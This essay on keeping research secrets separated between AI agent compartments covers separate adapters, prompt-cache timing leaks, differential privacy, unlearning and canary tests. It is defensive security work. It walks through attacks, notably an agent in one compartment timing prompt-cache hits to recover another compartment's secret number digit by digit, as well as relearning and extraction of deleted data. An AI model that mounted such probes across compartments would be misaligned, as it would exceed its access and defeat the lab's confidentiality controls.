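Learning new behaviour may be harder than learning new facts. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) tried to use the FlexOlmo method for post-training. With the shared layers frozen, reinforcement learning on mathematics made no progress. A tool-use expert scored 20.3 with the layers that handle individual tokens frozen and 46.4 with them unfrozen.

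The failure may depend more on which weights could change than on how many. LoRA can also modify attention layers, and Fallah and colleagues trained a model to resist attacks by updating only an adapter. *FlexMoRE* (2026) reports that low-rank versions of FlexOlmo's experts matched or beat the originals on most benchmarks with a third of the memory. So adapters can probably hold a compartment's facts and narrow skills, but these experiments don't show whether one can absorb months of research experience.

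Morrison and colleagues solved their problem by unfreezing the shared layers during reinforcement learning, then averaging them across all four experts. This suited their goal of updates that took little compute, but it would break the compartments, because every agent would run on layers shaped by all four experts' training. A developer could skip the averaging and give each compartment its own copy of those layers. That would restore the separation, but the server could no longer batch those layers' computation across compartments.

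### Lessons that stop at the boundary

When a data agent learns to repair a common crash, its adapter stores both the repair and what it has learned about the data mixture. No reliable method can separate the two afterwards, so agents in other compartments have to learn the repair themselves. If the laboratory runs 1,000 jobs a day and a fault occurs in one of every 1,000, a shared model encounters it about once a day, but the model for a compartment with a quarter of the jobs encounters it about once every four days.

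*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more broadly that strict partitioning of parameters is impractical because restricted knowledge and general abilities can't be cleanly separated without damaging the model. This argument is strong against dividing up a model that has already learned both, but weaker against adapters that were separate from the start, because general abilities stay in the base model. However, any new general skill that an agent learns while working still ends up in only one adapter.

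Morrison and colleagues' results suggest that the loss may be small within each compartment's own specialty. Their mathematics expert scored 55.8 on mathematics by itself and 56.2 in the combined model, while their code expert scored 50.4 on code by itself and 49.9 combined, so adding the other experts barely changed either score. However, the parts of the recipe depend on each other far more than these test subjects do, and separate adapters block the lessons about how those parts fit together.

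*DOMBA* (2024) suggests a way to share some lessons. It trains two models on different groups of restricted documents and combines their predictions so that a word is unlikely if either model gives it a low probability. The combined predictions would keep a repair that agents in both groups had learned and would probably suppress a secret known to only one group. This protection is statistical, and it fails if both groups know the secret. That could happen in the recipe, because optimizer settings can reflect the data order.

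A developer who wants a stricter rule could train a fifth adapter only on lessons that reviewers have released, and load it in every compartment. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues' design already has a shared adapter beneath the separate ones. If reviewers released a lesson by mistake, the fifth adapter could carry it into every compartment.

### When the base model changes

Because BA is a correction to a particular weight matrix W, an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. Morrison and colleagues' larger branches have the same limitation, so upgrading their base model means retraining every expert. The laboratory in the example would have to retrain six adapters for each new base model. To do that it would have to keep the old trajectories, so they could still be stolen.

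The new base is also the most likely place for the separation to fail, because the developer will be tempted to train it on all four compartments' records. Keeping the adapters apart would then not protect what the base had learned from those records.

### What the server still shares

Even with separate adapters, information can leak between compartments through the server's prompt cache. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions. To save time, a server can keep the key-value cache for that text and reuse it for later requests that start the same way. Replies to those requests begin sooner, so an agent that measures the delay can tell that someone recently sent the same opening.

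Suppose a data agent's prompt begins with a standard heading and then gives the share of code in the mixture as a four-digit number. An agent in another compartment could send the same heading with different first digits, see which reply starts fastest, and then do the same for each remaining digit. This would take at most 40 guesses, compared with up to 10,000 for guessing the whole number at once. Real attacks are harder because servers usually store text in blocks of several tokens, so the attacker has to guess a whole block at a time. Network delays also blur the timing, and each guess enters the cache, so the measurement is hard to repeat.

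Separate adapters prevent most leaks through this route. An adapter changes the model's intermediate results, so the server can't reuse one compartment's cache for another without changing the output. A correctly built server therefore checks that both the adapter and the text match before reusing a cache. The leak remains between agents that share an adapter, or that run on the base model before their compartments have trained their own.

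The developer can prevent this by giving each compartment its own cache. If all agents start with the same 10,000 tokens of instructions, storing the results takes about 5 gigabytes for the example model. Four compartments would need 21 gigabytes and would process the instructions four times instead of once, which is manageable. Turning off reuse altogether requires much more computation, because 1,000 sessions would process 10 million tokens of instructions instead of 40,000.

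## Limiting leakage statistically, and removing what was learned

Separate adapters protect a secret by keeping what a model learns in one compartment out of the others. Some developers will still want a single set of weights trained on data from all four compartments. They can use differential privacy to limit how much each compartment changes the weights during training, or try to remove a compartment's influence afterwards, which is called unlearning.

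### A weaker form of noninterference

Noninterference requires an agent's outputs to have exactly the same probabilities whatever another compartment contains. Differential privacy allows a difference but limits its size. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, call a randomised procedure A (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

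for every set S of possible results and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in the contents of one protected unit, such as one record. Here A is the training procedure and its result is the trained weights. If ε and δ are both zero, the record has no influence on the weights, which is noninterference again. A larger ε allows more influence, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

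Suppose a secret learning rate appears in only one record, and a thief has 1,000 equally plausible guesses. Ignoring δ, weights trained with ε = 1 can raise the thief's confidence in the right guess from 0.1% to at most 0.27%. With ε = 8, they can raise it to at most 75%.

The usual training method, as Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, changes ordinary training in two places.

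1. Draw a random batch of records and compute each record's gradient separately.
2. Clip the gradients: if one is longer than a chosen limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total.
4. Divide by the batch size and move the weights a small step in that direction.

Clipping limits how much one record can change the weights, and the noise hides the remaining change. Before training, the developer chooses σ to keep the total privacy loss over all planned updates within ε. In the simplest accounting, the losses add up, so 100 updates at ε = 0.01 give a total of 1. More precise accounting shows that less noise is enough, but if every unit takes part in every update, the noise in each update must still grow with the square root of the number of updates. For the same total ε, a live-training loop that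 makes 1,750 updates a year would need about 42 times as much noise in each update as a single update would need.

The guarantee also covers anything people later compute from the weights without going back to the original data. No way of questioning the model can reveal more than the limit allows, and neither can training a successor on its answers.

### Why the protected unit must be a whole compartment

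The protection depends on what counts as one unit. Most research protects single records, which works well if each secret appears in only one. Chua and colleagues point out that this gives weaker protection to people who contribute more records. In the study's collection of emails from the energy company Enron, the median sender had written 2 emails and the busiest 5,049.

If training protects one record with ε, it protects a group of k records with only kε. For ε = 1 and k = 50, the group's ε is 50, and exp(50) is about 5 × 10²¹. The thief with 1,000 guesses could then become practically certain. The allowance δ grows too, to

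δ (exp(kε) − 1) / (exp(ε) − 1)

which for δ = 0.00001 comes to about 3 × 10¹⁶. Since no probability exceeds 1, the guarantee has become empty. Tighter calculations exist for this training method, but 50 is also a low estimate of k. In a laboratory with 1,000 jobs a day, a quarter of them in the optimizer compartment, 50 settings files with the same learning rate could pile up in five hours.

A secret can stay private even when the guarantee is empty. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in training data, each between 1 and 50 times, and fine-tuned four models of about 1 to 2 billion parameters. They then gave each model the text before an address or number and checked whether it produced the rest. After ordinary training, Llama 3.2 1B revealed 16% of the items that appeared five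 times, 64% of those that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared twenty times. With clipping but no noise, items had to appear more often before the model revealed them, but it still revealed every item that appeared 50 times.

With clipping and noise at ε = 5 per record, 9,600 attempts extracted nothing from any of the four models, even though the simple formula gives ε = 250 for 50 copies. But Llama became much less accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 81% with clipping alone and 47% with noise added, where guessing would score about 33%.

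These results are weak evidence about the recipe, because an item repeated 50 times made up only 0.06% of the training examples. A learning rate that appears in a quarter of the laboratory's jobs would affect the weights far more often. To get a guarantee that covers the learning rate, the developer has to treat everything in the optimizer compartment as one unit. Chua and colleagues do this for people by averaging the gradients from each person's records, clipping the average and adding noise. The same method works for compartments, but only if there are many of them.

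### Four compartments are too few

Suppose an update changes a single number, and each compartment can push it up or down by at most 1. Replacing one compartment's contents can therefore change the total by at most 2. Hiding that change at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 7.5, however many compartments there are.

| Sources | Total push if all agree | Noise | Push divided by noise |
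|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 7.5 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 7.5 | 130,000 |

With four compartments, the noise is almost twice as large as their largest possible combined push. Even when all four agree, the update goes the wrong way about 30% of the time. With a million sources, the noise hardly matters. But a lesson found in only one source contributes a push of 1 against noise of 7.5 in every row of the table.

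A real update is worse for the developer, because clipping limits the length of the whole push while the noise goes into every parameter separately. In the earlier example of an adapter with 16.8 million parameters, the noise would have a total length of about 31,000, while the combined push from the four compartments would have a length of at most 4. More updates wouldn't help, since each would need more noise.

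The developer could accept a larger ε. At ε = 8, the noise in the single-number example falls to about 1.2, and a lesson that all four compartments share would usually survive. But at that setting, the thief with 1,000 guesses could become 75% sure of the right one.

The same problem arises in federated learning, where several parties train a common model without pooling their raw data. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) says that projects using people's phones can have millions of participants, while those joining organisations usually have fewer than a hundred. Liu and colleagues explain that small groups also lose the benefit of random sampling, because organisations normally take part in every round. When each update uses a small random share of a million phones, an observer can't tell whether a given phone took part, so less noise is needed.

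Liu and colleagues therefore protect the individual records inside each organisation. That works for a group of hospitals, where patients' records are private but the hospitals' participation usually isn't. The recipe needs broader protection, because the secret is what the whole optimizer compartment has learned. Running more experiments wouldn't help either. *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (2020) recommends more parties or more data per party to reduce the effect of the noise, but when the protected unit is a whole compartment, clipping limits its update to the same length whether it ran ten jobs or ten thousand.

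### What a private model learns

Google's VaultGemma shows how well the method can work with enough data. The model has 1 billion parameters, and at its release in September 2025 it was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each of the 100,000 updates used about 518,000 sequences, drawn at random from a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. A noise multiplier σ of only 0.61 was enough because each update used so many sequences and any particular sequence had such a small chance of being included.

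The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of a similar Google model trained without privacy and of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Recalling facts (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

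VaultGemma fell furthest behind Gemma 3 in recalling facts. The models also differ in training data and design, but private training should hurt recall more than other abilities because many facts appear in only a few documents. In Google's VaultGemma announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially can't recall a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally recall one that appears in many.

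Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi chose about 14,500 passages that appear at least five times in a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.9% for the larger Gemma 2 2B. This doesn't contradict Google's guarantee, which treats each copy of a repeated passage as a separate unit.

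Private training is also practical for larger models. Google has used it to fine-tune models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026).

Differential privacy preserves what many sources have in common and hides what only one of them knows. That suits a company whose coding assistant learns from a million customers. If the protected unit is the customer, the assistant can learn a common fix for a common error while one customer's private algorithm stays hidden. But an algorithmic insight is usually known to only one source. If private training hides the optimizer compartment's discovery from a thief, it also keeps the discovery from improving the shared model, and improving that model was the reason to train on the compartment's work.

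### Removing a source exactly

Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned something it shouldn't have. *FIT to Forget* (2026) distinguishes exact from approximate unlearning. Exact unlearning must produce the same distribution of models as training again without the unwanted data would. Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights until the model behaves much as if it had never seen that data.

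A developer can always remove data exactly by retraining from the beginning without it. It takes less computation to return to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the data arrived, and repeat the later training without the unwanted records. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested whether this method can exactly reproduce a run that never used the deleted data. Its program recorded the examples, random seed and learning rate for every small batch. To delete data, the program went back to the last checkpoint from before the data appeared and repeated the recorded steps, with blanks in place of the deleted examples. With a random 5% of the examples deleted, all 2.8 billion parameters of the Pythia 2.8B model matched those of a separate reference run bit for bit.

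A developer can replay a training run only if they recorded its details in advance. How much they must repeat depends on when the first unwanted record appeared. If m records are scattered at random through the training, the first appears on average 1/(m + 1) of the way through, so deleting 99 records means repeating about 99% of the run. To remove what the model learned from a compartment that has contributed since the first day, the developer has to go back to the weights from before any compartment's work.

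Rollback is most useful after a single accident. Suppose someone mixes one optimizer file into the data for a live update, and the developer notices ten days later. At five hours per update, that was 48 versions ago. The developer can return to the version before the mistake, but the agents spent those ten days working with weights trained on the file. To be certain of removing its influence, the developer also has to leave the trajectories from those ten days out of training.

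In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu and Pang (2025) extracted deleted data after exact unlearning by using the pre-unlearning model to guide the new one. A developer should therefore also destroy the contaminated checkpoints from after an accident, while keeping those from before it.

### When unlearned knowledge comes back

Approximate unlearning avoids most of this work. The developer typically trains the model to do badly on the unwanted material while keeping its performance on everything else. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a model's score on the material it was supposed to forget dropped from 78.9 to 0, but further training brought the knowledge back. Changes made while the model was running did not restore it, nor did compressing the model's weights.

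Later methods have the same weakness. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability when tested on facts about fictional authors. It still performed worse after a single pass of training on the forgotten facts. This retraining test is somewhat unfair, because any model would learn something from being trained on those facts.

Training on other material gives better evidence that the knowledge was never removed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after harmless training that doesn't include it, while a model retrained without the content shouldn't. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested three methods for removing knowledge of hazardous biology from a 7-billion-parameter model. Nearly all of that knowledge returned after 200 training steps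 of eight examples each. The most resistant method held up fairly well against training on ordinary Wikipedia text, but not on related documents.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that unlearned knowledge returns because most methods mainly alter the strongest directions in the model's internal representations, which further training easily restores. A method that targets weaker directions substantially reduced this recovery. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that slows recovery but still falls short of retraining.

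None of this requires an attacker in a laboratory with live training. If the developer makes the shared model unlearn the optimizer settings, the next update trains it on closely related work by the data and architecture agents. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests saving the unlearning step as a correction and adding it again after each round of training. This takes little compute, but it works only while the developer controls the weights. The correction is also sensitive, because anyone who has it and the corrected weights can subtract it to recover the earlier weights.

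The recipe is harder to unlearn than a set of facts about one author, because the developer would have to identify what to forget, and months of optimizer work contain general skill as well as secret settings. Approximate unlearning could still stop ordinary employees from coming across a secret by accident, but it gives little protection against someone who steals the weights and can train them further.

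### Everywhere else the data went

Removing what an agent has learned takes more than changing its weights. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can stop answering a question from its weights and still find the answer in its memory or through a tool. A fact may also have been copied from a conversation into a summary, a search index and a user profile, so deleting the original record leaves those copies in place.

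The table shows what complete removal could involve if an optimizer secret had spread through the laboratory.

| Where the secret went | How to remove it | What else the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| A note | Delete it and its old versions | The lesson in the note |
| A store rewritten by dreaming | Return to the earlier store and repeat the dream without the session | Later dreams based on the result |
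| A compartment's adapter | Retrain that adapter on clean sessions | Lessons from the excluded sessions |
| Shared weights | Return to a clean checkpoint | Later updates, unless clean records allow a replay |
| A successor model | Retrain it on clean records | Most of the cost of the first run |
| Another compartment's code | Find and replace the affected choices | Work that relied on them |

The order in which the developer cleans the weights and the stored notes also matters. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a loop called parameter-memory backflow, in which the two recontaminate each other. If the developer cleans the weights first, an agent can still read the secret in an old note and use it in its next job, and the next update can train on that job. The developer should therefore pause training until both are clean.

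The system in *Agentic Unlearning* follows the links from a deleted record to everything derived from it. It deletes items that depend only on that record and marks those that also depend on other records as invalid. *Agentic Unlearning* warns that this may miss information that has moved between agents through a shared store, which is how the secret would have crossed between compartments. Labels would help here because the developer could search for everything carrying the optimizer label.

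### Testing with planted markers

The developer can check for leaks with canaries, harmless markers planted where a secret might escape. One kind, included in RAND's level 4, is altered recipes and settings planted to catch outside leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these "canary traps". Each recipient gets a unique version, so a leaked copy helps identify the person, group or compartment it came from.

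To check a shared model for leaks between compartments, the developer could invent 1,000 equally plausible dataset names for each compartment and choose one of them at random. The chosen name goes into that compartment's work about as often as the real secret does, and the other 999 go nowhere. After an update, the developer gives an agent in another compartment a sentence that ends just before the name and ranks all 1,000 names by the probability the model gives them. Researchers call the result exposure:

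exposure = log₂(number of names) − log₂(rank of the planted name)

A planted name in 500th place has an exposure of 1 bit, and one in first place has about 10. Because the developer chose the name at random, it would come first about once in 1,000 tests without a leak. Four compartments make 12 pairs of source and destination, so about 1% of rounds would put a planted name first by chance. A developer who sees a first place should repeat the test with a new name before shutting anything down.

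A confirmed result shows that information crossed between compartments and which one it came from, but a separate test is needed to show whether anyone could get the name out by asking. Noor and colleagues checked whether exposure and two other statistical scores could predict which planted items their models would reveal. The scores' predictions rated only 0.54 to 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

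Negative results are harder to interpret. If the developer plants 300 markers and recovers none, the true recovery rate is probably below 1%, but this estimate applies only to similar markers that are repeated equally often and attacked in the same way. Google's test of a million samples recovered nothing from VaultGemma, but a test that concentrated on repeated text recovered 7.6% of the passages.

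A made-up name is also easier to keep out of the weights than a useful technique, because agents gain nothing by using it. The developer could also plant a more realistic canary by building a fault into an internal tool, with sixteen equally good workarounds, and telling only the optimizer agents about one of them. If agents in other compartments chose that workaround much more than one time in sixteen, the lesson had probably leaked to them.

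The test also has to match what the attacker can do. An insider can only ask the model questions, but someone with stolen weights can first train the model on related material, which has brought back knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. The developer should therefore fine-tune a copy of the model for a few hundred steps and look for the markers again.
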